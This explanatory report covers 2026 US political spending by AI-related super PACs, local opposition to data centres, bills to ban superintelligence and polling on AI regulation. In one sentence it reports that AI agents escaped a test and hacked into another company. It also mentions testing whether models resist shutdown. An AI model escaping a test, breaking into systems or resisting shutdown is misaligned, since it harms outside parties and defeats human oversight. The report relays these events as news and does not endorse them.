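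Public First Action then gave Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million between April and June, according to Axios. Citation Needed also lists a $3 million transfer on 16 April, apparently to the Republican arm. These transfers brought the nonprofit's total contributions to roughly $18 million by the end of June.

Individuals gave the super PACs far less, a little over $4 million. These donors included Anthropic employees and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending and that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz's super PAC had particularly motivated him.

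Most of the network's election money therefore came from people whose names voters could not look up. Leading the Future was more open about its donors, because its filings list those behind nearly all of its campaign spending. Public First Action's secrecy is awkward because it lists accountability and transparency as its first AI policy issue and asks AI companies to disclose more. It told Transformer that its policy is not to comment on donors. Cohen thought the arrangement "seems pretty standard", which is true of American politics but does not help voters who want to know who paid.

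The condition also does less to separate Anthropic from the campaigns than it might appear, because the gift can free up other donors' money. If Public First Action had planned to spend $15 million from other donors on public education, it could use Anthropic's gift for that instead and give the $15 million to super PACs.

Under tax law, a gift restricted to education can also raise the amount a group may spend on elections. A 501(c)(4) group may not make election work its primary activity, which is usually taken to mean that it must spend less than half of its money that way. A nonprofit that spends $30 million from unrestricted donors can therefore put just under $15 million into elections. If it also receives and spends $20 million restricted to education, its total spending rises to $50 million and its election limit to just under $25 million. The limit rises by $10 million even though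 none of the restricted gift is spent on elections.

Without the nonprofit's accounts, it is impossible to tell whether this happened. Transformer wrote in April that Public First Action might have to keep its election spending well below half. It also suggested that the network might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money. That judgement has not held up well. The super PACs had spent $3.48 million when Transformer published it, and Citation Needed later counted $23.3 million across 14 races, more than half of it in support of Alex Bores.

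Like Leading the Future's nonprofit, Public First Action can run issue advertisements that name politicians. One said that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* describes another project, which supports Republicans who have backed guardrails, including Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Byron Donalds. Leading the Future has funded a committee supporting Donalds' campaign for governor of Florida. Either the two networks interpreted his record differently, or each wanted the goodwill of a likely governor.

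### How much the network raised

Public First's announced totals need the same caution as Leading the Future's. According to NOTUS, the network pledged $50 million to support candidates of both parties. Carson said in February that it had raised nearly $50 million, and in April that the nonprofit had more than $50 million in cash. By 30 June, Public First Action reported a total of over $80 million, a quarter of it received in the previous ten days. It attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's spending.

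The public cannot check these figures, but the filings show how much money reached the super PACs. Those super PACs spent $23.3 million, less than half of the pledge. Leading the Future spent $37.6 million by the same tracker's count.

If the $80 million figure is accurate, Anthropic had supplied no more than a quarter of it, since the company made its second gift three weeks later. The remaining $60 million or so would have come from other donors, most of them anonymous. Even with the second gift, Anthropic's share is at most about two-fifths. It would be safer to call Anthropic by far the largest publicly identified donor than to describe the network as "funded chiefly" by the company, as Citation Needed does.

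### Does Anthropic gain from the rules it wants?

Molly White, an independent researcher who criticises the technology industry, told Michigan Public that the contest between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Some suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic.

A company that funds the campaign for stronger safeguards could benefit from it in several ways. If it already tests its models heavily and publishes its safety plans, it has little to change when a law requires both, while a less careful rival must hire people and may have to delay a release. Regulation can also protect established companies against newcomers. If safety testing costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 4% for one that takes in $500 million. A company that markets itself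 as careful may also benefit when voters and customers worry more about safety.

Anthropic replied in February that effective regulation "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also said that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, to avoid holding back smaller developers. The thresholds in the California and New York laws are consistent with this. OpenAI, Google and Meta can afford the same compliance staff as Anthropic, so a publishing requirement would give Anthropic little advantage over them.

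The charge is stronger against some of the company's other proposals. Anthropic wants the government to act against "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers without permission. That may well serve national security, as Anthropic argues, but it would also protect the company's main product from imitators. Mandatory outside evaluation and a government power to block releases could burden new companies trying to catch up, but they could also hurt Anthropic, which would have a lot to lose if an official held back its best model.

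The donor lists make a purely commercial explanation less likely. According to Axios, employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the Public First super PAC more than $2 million. Google and OpenAI employees have no obvious financial reason to help a competitor impose costs on their own employers. Anthropic employees stand to gain if their company does well, so their donations are weaker evidence of a non-commercial motive.

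Outsiders probably can't settle the question of motive. Anthropic may believe what it says about danger and also expect to profit from acting on it. Its financial interest is a good reason to examine the details of each proposal, especially who has to comply and who does the evaluating, but a rule that prevents a catastrophe is worth having whichever company proposed it. Leading the Future's donors have at least as clear an interest in light rules, and their arguments deserve the same treatment.

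### Answering money with money

A spokesperson for Public First Action told Transformer that the group was amplifying the public's wishes "in an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". The group's network has itself spent more than $23 million on elections, which weakens the complaint. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes the safety side in its criticism, listing Anthropic with OpenAI, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz among donors who together gave over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits. It argues that a tiny group of very rich companies and people is drowning out everyone else, and it calls for overturning the legal framework that permits unlimited spending.

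Anthropic gave its defence in advance, noting in February that "vast resources" had already gone to organisations opposing safeguards. Refusing to spend would not change the campaign finance system, and it would give opponents the advantage by leaving legislators under pressure from only one side. It is consistent to want stricter limits on election money and to use the current rules until Congress or the courts change them.

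Countering an opponent is a fair defence of spending, but each side can use it to justify the next increase. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argues in Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future was a reaction to Anthropic's work on state laws. Public First formed in reaction to Leading the Future, then raised $20 million in ten days by pointing to its opponent's attacks. Candidates who have no view on AI may conclude they need a wealthy backer on one side or the other.

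The defence also doesn't justify anonymity, because Public First could match its opponent's advertising spending and still publish its donors' names.

### Groups that want voters to think about AI

Public First Action told Axios in February that it wanted AI policy to become a standard campaign topic (*Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*, 2026). Yet its super PACs, like Leading the Future's, mostly ran ads about other topics. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) contrasts them with two smaller groups that wanted AI itself to be the issue.

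Progressive organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that launched on 18 June 2026. Tech workers, labour unions and parents funded it. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, reported that the group had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million. Twelve days after the launch it held less than $400,000 in cash, so it had either spent most of the $5 million or counted money that donors had only promised.

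Its aims are broader than Public First's. It campaigns for workers' rights as well as safety rules, and against attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. Blavity quotes Thomas as telling the New York Times about an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector". Stewart hopes to persuade Republicans, so he could hardly use that language with them.

In October, Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million of online and streaming advertisements against three candidates backed by Leading the Future. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that two were Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona. The third was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in California whose opponent was a democratic socialist. The group wanted candidates of either party to have to explain the industry's support for them.

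Tomorrow Together is a Democratic group that attacks Republicans. Rob Flaherty, who ran digital strategy for President Biden, and Karthik Ganapathy, a former communications director for Senator Bernie Sanders, started it in September 2026. It announced $4 million of advertising against four House Republicans: Derrick Van Orden in Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani in Arizona, Rob Bresnahan in Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett in Michigan. It then added $2.5 million against Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026).

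The case against the four House members rested on a single vote in May 2025 for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026) describes how some of the advertisements warned that chatbots could groom and manipulate children, then blamed the Republicans for blocking state safety laws. Others mentioned data centres, lost jobs and the end of the world. The attack was somewhat unfair, because the members had voted on a whole package of taxes and spending, and the ban never took effect. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

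Flaherty and Ganapathy chose this line of attack after polling the four districts. According to *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026), voters there trusted Democrats seven to ten points more than Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, and disliked bans on state rules even more than they disliked data centres. Tomorrow Together commissioned these polls and released them to promote its campaign, so they are better evidence of its strategy than of public opinion. Flaherty called the campaign "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy".

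Public First helps its allies win with whatever message suits the district, and hopes they will support safeguards in office. Tomorrow Together instead wants to show politicians that voters will punish them for voting against state AI laws. That would influence even members of Congress who receive no money from either side. But its attacks tie the issue to one party, while Public First Action is spending millions to keep Republican support.

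## The case against the AI build-out and against the industry's money

Leading the Future wants companies to build AI quickly under light rules, and Public First wants them to build it under stricter ones. Many Americans on the left and the right would rather they built less of it. Some oppose data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Some would halt or ban the most advanced systems, and some object to AI companies' election spending whichever side it favours. These opponents do not form a single movement. For example, a farmer in Ohio who fights the rezoning of land for a data centre may have no opinion about superintelligence and may use a chatbot every day.

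### Opposition to a data centre nearby

Gallup first asked about data centres in March 2026, when 71% of Americans opposed building one for AI in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Only 7% were strongly in favour. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to one has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

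The measured level of opposition depends heavily on the question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from February and March. Annenberg's earlier figure was therefore about 49%, in roughly the same weeks that Gallup found 71%. The rise is easier to trust than either level. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) cites a Stockton University poll in which opposition grew as the location got closer to home. New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town.

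In November, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported big majorities against a local data centre, both nationally and in every Senate battleground. Lundry puts CBS's national figure at 76%, with 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed. NBC's exit poll also found 76%, but the large broadcasters have usually shared one exit poll, so this is probably the same finding. A separate Associated Press survey of voters found about three-quarters opposed.

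In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centres to explain their view in their own words, and half mentioned the resources the centres consume, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned traffic, land use or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. In an October survey that OpenAI paid for, utility bills were the most common concern at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15% each. Bills may have become a bigger worry over the summer, or the difference may come from the surveys' methods.

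Neither survey suggests that opposition to data centres is mainly opposition to AI. Annenberg found that broader views of AI stayed stable while opposition to data centres rose. A vote against a data centre is therefore weak evidence that the voter wants AI development to stop.

### How a data centre could raise a household's bill

A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, so the local utility may need new power lines and generators. Suppose these cost $100 million a year and the utility has 500,000 household customers. If the data centre pays only $60 million, the remaining $40 million adds $80 a year to each household's bill. If it pays the full cost and also helps pay to maintain the existing grid, bills could fall. Heavy new demand can also raise the price of electricity across a region, including for people whose utility serves no data centre.

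The effect of data centres on utility bills depends on the terms the utility offers and on the state regulators who approve its prices. In Georgia, voters elect those regulators to the Public Service Commission. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that data centres' effect on bills became a major issue in the commission's 2025 special elections, and that Democrats won control of the commission in 2026 for the first time in thirty years.

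A University of Houston poll found that 76% of Texas voters thought a new local data centre would raise their electric bill. The poll doesn't measure how much data centres have actually added to bills, and electricity prices also rise for other reasons, such as the cost of fuel and of repairing old lines.

### Secrecy

Residents also complain that officials settle these projects before the public hears of them. In Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people, the mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer Applied Digital in July 2025. Michael Swartz, a resident, says townspeople learned of the data centre only about three weeks before construction began that September. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* that Swartz worried about noise because an elementary school stood within about a mile of the site.

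Developers have reason to keep projects confidential, since an early announcement can raise land prices and alert competitors. Applied Digital told Rogelberg that it holds town halls and private meetings well beyond what the law requires. But residents have little chance to change a project if the meeting comes after officials have agreed to it. In the OpenAI-funded survey, 28% said politicians who weren't listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the facilities themselves.

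### What the November measures asked

News reports said that voters had rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026, a figure from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Some of the measures listed in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) proposed a restriction and others proposed to allow development, so opponents of data centres had to vote yes on some and no on others.

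| What the measure proposed | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Ban large data centres, or nearly all of them | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Adopt zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Require a public vote on certain large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
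| Require financial guarantees from developers seeking certain tax breaks | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
| Advise officials against data centres | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Advise officials in favour of data centres | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Allow development at a particular site, or keep a deal with a developer | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Rejected |
| Require extra review of large developments | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

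The count is correct, but "rejected data centres" is imprecise. In 26 of the 41 contests, voters banned or paused development or opposed a particular site or deal. Nine of the votes only advised officials, and another five set conditions that a developer might be able to meet.

The one supposed victory for data centres was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters defeated a ballot measure by 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the measure would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. It would not have affected the data centre already under construction. The mayor said it would have burdened other businesses and cost too much for a city of Harwood's size. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether voters like data centres.

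Other counts differ slightly. Lundry, who built a tracker of the measures, counts 47, including more votes in small Maine towns, and finds that the restrictive side won 46, with Harwood again the exception. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), written the day after the election, says opponents lost two of 41.

By Lundry's count, the restrictive side took 73% of about 260,000 votes. It averaged 79% on specific projects but only 51% on procedural rules that did not mention data centres. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters overturned the city council's rezoning of some 546 acres with about 80% of the vote, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

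These places are not representative of the country. Ohio had 21 of Ballotpedia's 41 measures, Illinois seven, Maine four and Kansas three, with one each in six other states. The average measure drew about 5,500 votes. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where a project has already angered people or where organisers have gathered signatures. The national polls are better evidence of how many Americans object, but the ballot measures show that people still object when their vote has consequences.

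Opponents had practical reasons to go to the voters. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, communities turned to ballot measures after Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide pause. Port Washington, Wisconsin, held the first such vote in April and approved restrictions by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). A voter-approved ban can also bind later officials. After a vote in Monterey Park, California, one organiser told Governing that future city councils could not overturn the ban, even if developers funded friendly candidates.

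### Jobs, tax revenue and local bans

Supporters of data centres mostly point to the local economy. In Gallup's April survey, 55% of those who favoured a local data centre mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue. The Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, said the Monterey Park vote signalled that the area was "closed for business".

Building a data centre takes many workers, but running one usually takes far fewer, so the argument about permanent jobs is fairly weak for such an expensive project. Tax revenue may matter more. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Meta's plan for a $1 billion data centre in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people. If local governments could tax the full investment at 1% a year, they would collect $10 million annually, or $500 per resident. Piqua's voters nevertheless recalled the mayor and two city commissioners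 who had backed the project. They also approved an outright ban, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

Governments often give up part of the revenue to attract the project. Ruddock cites an estimate by the research group Good Jobs First that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost the state close to $3.3 billion. A Texas organiser told Ruddock that rural people resented hearing there was no money for their schools while the state gave billions to data centres. The exemption could still pay for itself if the companies would otherwise have built elsewhere, but some would have come to Texas anyway for its land and energy.

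Reason, a libertarian magazine, calls the backlash a "moral panic" and agrees with President Trump about the benefits of data centres. Opinion moved fast, but people had little reason to think about data centres until developers proposed them nearby, and worries about noise or a contract with the utility are not irrational. A more serious problem for opponents is that a local ban may only move a project elsewhere. If Piqua refuses a data centre and a town 50 miles away accepts it, the regional grid carries much the same load and Piqua loses the tax revenue.

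Statewide limits are harder to avoid. New York and Texas had both paused permits for large data centres before the election. In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered the pause. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. Limits on that scale could slow AI development, which some politicians openly want.

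### Bills to halt or ban advanced AI

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed a national moratorium on new data centres in March 2026. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) opens with warnings about the catastrophic consequences of AI rather than concerns about electricity or water. It would stop construction even of data centres that were silent, cheap to power and popular with their neighbours, until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions. Gizmodo reports that these included government approval of AI systems before their release, measures to prevent job losses, and protection against higher electricity prices.

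In September, Sanders went further and proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. The bill would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

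Anthropic favours giving the government power to block releases, but under that approach companies could keep developing more powerful systems if they showed that each one was safe enough. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence regardless of any safety test. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, presents the bill as a response to security lapses at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, gives the bill's two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government.

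A court could read the first definition as a ban on products that millions of people use, because current models already match skilled people at a great many tasks. The second definition is closer to the danger Sanders describes, but regulators could hardly test a system for such an ability by letting it try. They would have to infer it from narrower tests, such as whether a model can break into secure computers or resist being shut down, and experts would disagree about where to draw the line.

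Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". These warnings carry some weight because people whose pay depends on AI have little financial reason to make them. But they come from a few people among many thousands, and others with the same knowledge disagree.

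Some conservatives also support a ban. Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed an October 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. The letter called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. This is a weaker demand than the Sanders–Casar bill's because the prohibition could end.

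The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but many would not vote for a ban. Supporters would also need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. Cappelletti notes that Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, even from the heads of AI companies.

### The cost of falling behind

The main objection to a halt is that other countries would continue. This argument is much stronger against a halt than against California's reporting rules, because a two-year pause could let Chinese companies overtake American ones. Americans would also wait longer for any medical or scientific advances from the paused systems. The Data Center Coalition warned that the construction moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC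 announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

A planned bill from Sanders and Casar would ban artificial superintelligence and direct the United States to seek international agreements against it (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The American ban would take effect whether or not China had joined an agreement. Governments could partly verify compliance with such an agreement, because large data centres draw a lot of power and are hard to hide from satellites. Software improvements that achieved the same results with fewer computers would be harder to detect.

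Much of this disagreement depends on whether a country could control a superintelligent system once it had one. If it could, the first country to succeed would gain an enormous advantage, and giving up the race would be a serious loss. If nobody could control it, being first would not help, and even a unilateral American halt might provide valuable time. People who give both possibilities a substantial chance have reason to want an agreement with China but may still disagree about what to do without one.

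### Objections to the election spending

A person can support data centres and oppose any ban on AI, yet still object to the industry's election spending. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That averages more than $1.1 million per seat.

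In 2026, Public Citizen, a nonprofit that campaigns against corporate influence, published an analysis of what it called "corporate supremacist" super PACs. According to Sledge, the term refers to a new kind of committee modeled on Fairshake.

Unlike a political party, a single-industry committee that helps elect a senator doesn't have to defend the senator's votes on taxes, war and health care. It can ignore them as long as the senator votes its way on one subject. This complaint applies to Public First as well as to Leading the Future.

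Some critics want politicians to refuse the money altogether. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times essay by two organisers from the progressive group Make the Road Action, criticises Democrats as well as Republicans who benefited from the technology industry's support. It calls for elected officials who are not "in the pockets of corporate giants".

Secrecy makes the objection stronger. The Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint about two Delaware companies that Leading the Future's party arms allegedly paid. The complaint matters because an advertising firm that works for both a super PAC and a candidate can pass the candidate's plans to the super PAC, which federal rules treat as possible illegal coordination. If the super PAC's reports name only a shell company, outsiders cannot check whether this happened.

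The committees could answer that campaigns often pay one main contractor, which then hires others, and that the Federal Election Commission has long allowed campaigns to report only the first payment. Their reports may be adequate if the Delaware companies planned and managed the advertising, but the Center has a much better case if the companies only forwarded the money.

### The free-speech defence

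Defenders of unlimited spending argue that a right to speak about an election means little without the right to pay for an audience. Television advertisements cost money, so limiting what a group may spend also limits how many people it can reach. Defenders can also say that regulation directly affects AI companies, so it would be odd to let everyone except them argue about it at election time.

A fair rule against single-issue committees would also be hard to write. A law that silenced Leading the Future for focusing only on AI might also silence a group that focused only on abortion, gun rights or the climate. Critics of the AI industry use the same freedom. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, campaigns against attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections.

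Critics can reply that equal legal rights do not give people an equal hearing. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million, a million times as much as a voter who gave $25 to the other side. The Supreme Court has ruled that government may not restrict some people's speech to make others relatively louder, so critics who want spending limits probably need a constitutional amendment or a different Court. Public funding for candidates who rely on small donations is a more realistic remedy, because it adds speech without restricting anyone's.

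The free-speech defence is a much weaker argument for secrecy. In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure requirements, and the majority reasoned that voters could judge a message better if they knew who was paying for it. Congress could therefore require super PACs to name the firms that make their advertisements, and nonprofits to name the donors behind their election spending, without limiting how much either spends.

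## What Americans say they want done about AI

Allies of both funded networks claim public support. Public First Action says it is amplifying what voters want. On the other side, three-quarters of voters preferred a single national AI policy in the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, commissioned. Each claim is partly true. Large majorities, including most Republicans, want more regulation of AI, and most people would rather see it developed carefully than quickly. Opinion is much less firm on which level of government should write the rules, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

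### How pollsters choose whom to ask

A probability-based survey draws its respondents at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, such as the country's home addresses. Pollsters know each person's chance of selection, so they can calculate the likely size of the random error. An opt-in survey uses people who volunteer to answer questions online, often for small rewards. The pollster then weights the answers so that the sample matches the country on age, sex, education and perhaps past votes. This often works well, but volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting doesn't correct. For example, people who fill in online surveys every week may be more comfortable with AI than people who don't.

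The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a summer survey of 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel. For a result near 50%, a simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points (0.98 divided by the square root of 1,320). Weighting raised the variance by a factor of 1.67, which widens the margin to 3.5 points (2.7 times the square root of 1.67). About 19 in 20 such surveys would land within that distance of the true figure.

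The margin of error is wider for smaller groups, at about ten points for the 157 independents in the sample. The formula doesn't account for loaded questions, which can shift answers by much more than 3.5 points.

### Support for more regulation

The University of Southern California (USC) ran one of the largest recent surveys, using a probability-based panel. Of the 2,980 people who took part in October, 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans, and 72% of independents and others (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*).

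Annenberg asked a similar question between 16 June and 19 July, about whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. 68% chose too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Among Democrats, 80% chose too little, compared with 58% of Republicans, a wider gap than in the USC survey.

Some of the eight-point difference between the two surveys may be real change. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, describes an alarming few months for the industry. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked into another company, and an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. But survey panels differ, so comparing one pollster's results over time is safer. Annenberg's own figure rose from 65% in the spring to 68% in the summer, a change within the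 margin of error.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a clearer increase. In the progressive group's October poll, 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports similar results from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October, in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation.

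In April 2025, four months before Leading the Future launched, Quinnipiac (2025) found that Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, by 69% to 15%. This majority existed before the networks' campaign, so their advertising did not create it, and Leading the Future's spending has not noticeably reduced it.

### Concern about AI since 2021

The Pew Research Center has the longest consistent survey series, which asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. In June 2026 it surveyed 3,488 adults on its probability-based panel. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the full results.

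| Date | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and concern has barely changed since. Pew worded its 2021 question slightly differently, first describing AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. The current wording gave almost the same result in 2022, so the change in wording probably doesn't explain the later jump.

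AI became a much bigger political subject in 2026, but Pew's series suggests that the public had not suddenly turned against it, at least by June. Still, the share of people who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71%. Pew also found that concern was still rising among adults under 30, while most of the rise among older people came in the first two years. Gallup likewise found that Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, with the largest decline among young adults.

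Most people also think AI is moving too fast. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on a probability-based panel from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. In a Fox News poll in January, six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly.

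Polls differ on how many Americans want to slow AI down. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, while about a third were unsure or didn't answer. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac survey of 1,202 adults, taken a week later, in which nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Quinnipiac presented the slowdown as a way to understand the safety risks better, which probably won over people who would otherwise have been undecided.

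### Who is more hopeful

Men, frequent users of AI and people who feel financially secure view AI more favourably than other Americans do. In Navigator's poll, 35% of men were more hopeful than anxious about AI and 34% were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 21% and 45% of women. The gap was wider among parents, with fathers more hopeful by eight points and mothers more anxious by 25.

People who were confident about their own finances or the national economy were more hopeful than anxious about AI, by 44% to 29%, while those who were uneasy about either were more anxious than hopeful, by 49% to 23%. Workers with savings and secure jobs may see AI mainly as a useful tool, while people who are behind on the rent may see it as a threat to their income.

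Opinions differ most by how often people use AI. In Navigator's poll, frequent users were more hopeful than anxious, by 40% to 26%, while people who rarely or never used AI were more anxious than hopeful, by 58% to 11%. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already dislike it may avoid it, and these figures can't show which came first.

Most people who use AI a lot still favor regulating it. Among Annenberg's heavy users, 29% thought AI would be good for the country over ten years and 29% thought it would be bad, but 63% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. USC's figure for daily users was 73%, only three points below the figure for its whole sample. Even among people who told Navigator that they loved the technology, 57% wanted more regulation.

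The evidence conflicts on whether younger or older Americans are more worried about AI. Annenberg found that 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. The institute surveyed only likely voters and used opt-in web panels, which can have trouble finding attentive young respondents. Annenberg's sample deserves more weight, and Pew and Gallup have also found young people becoming more sceptical.

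Most Americans expect AI to benefit medical research. When Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect in 13 areas over the next ten years, this was the only one where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57% to 16%. People were most pessimistic about personal privacy, where 69% expected harm and 6% expected improvement, followed by children's safety online and jobs. This suggests that many people want rules that address particular harms without limiting the medical benefits.

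### Whom people trust to write and enforce the rules

Navigator asked people to pick up to three groups they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first, with 48%. A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration, got 33%. AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% trusted none of the choices.

Other surveys also show little trust in AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 74% said they did not trust the companies' leaders. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger safeguards, found that voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

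Trust in the government is not much higher. In a January Fox News poll, 63% of voters said they lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, little changed since 2023. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found in May 2026 that two-thirds had such doubts. In October, 57% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos that the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress.

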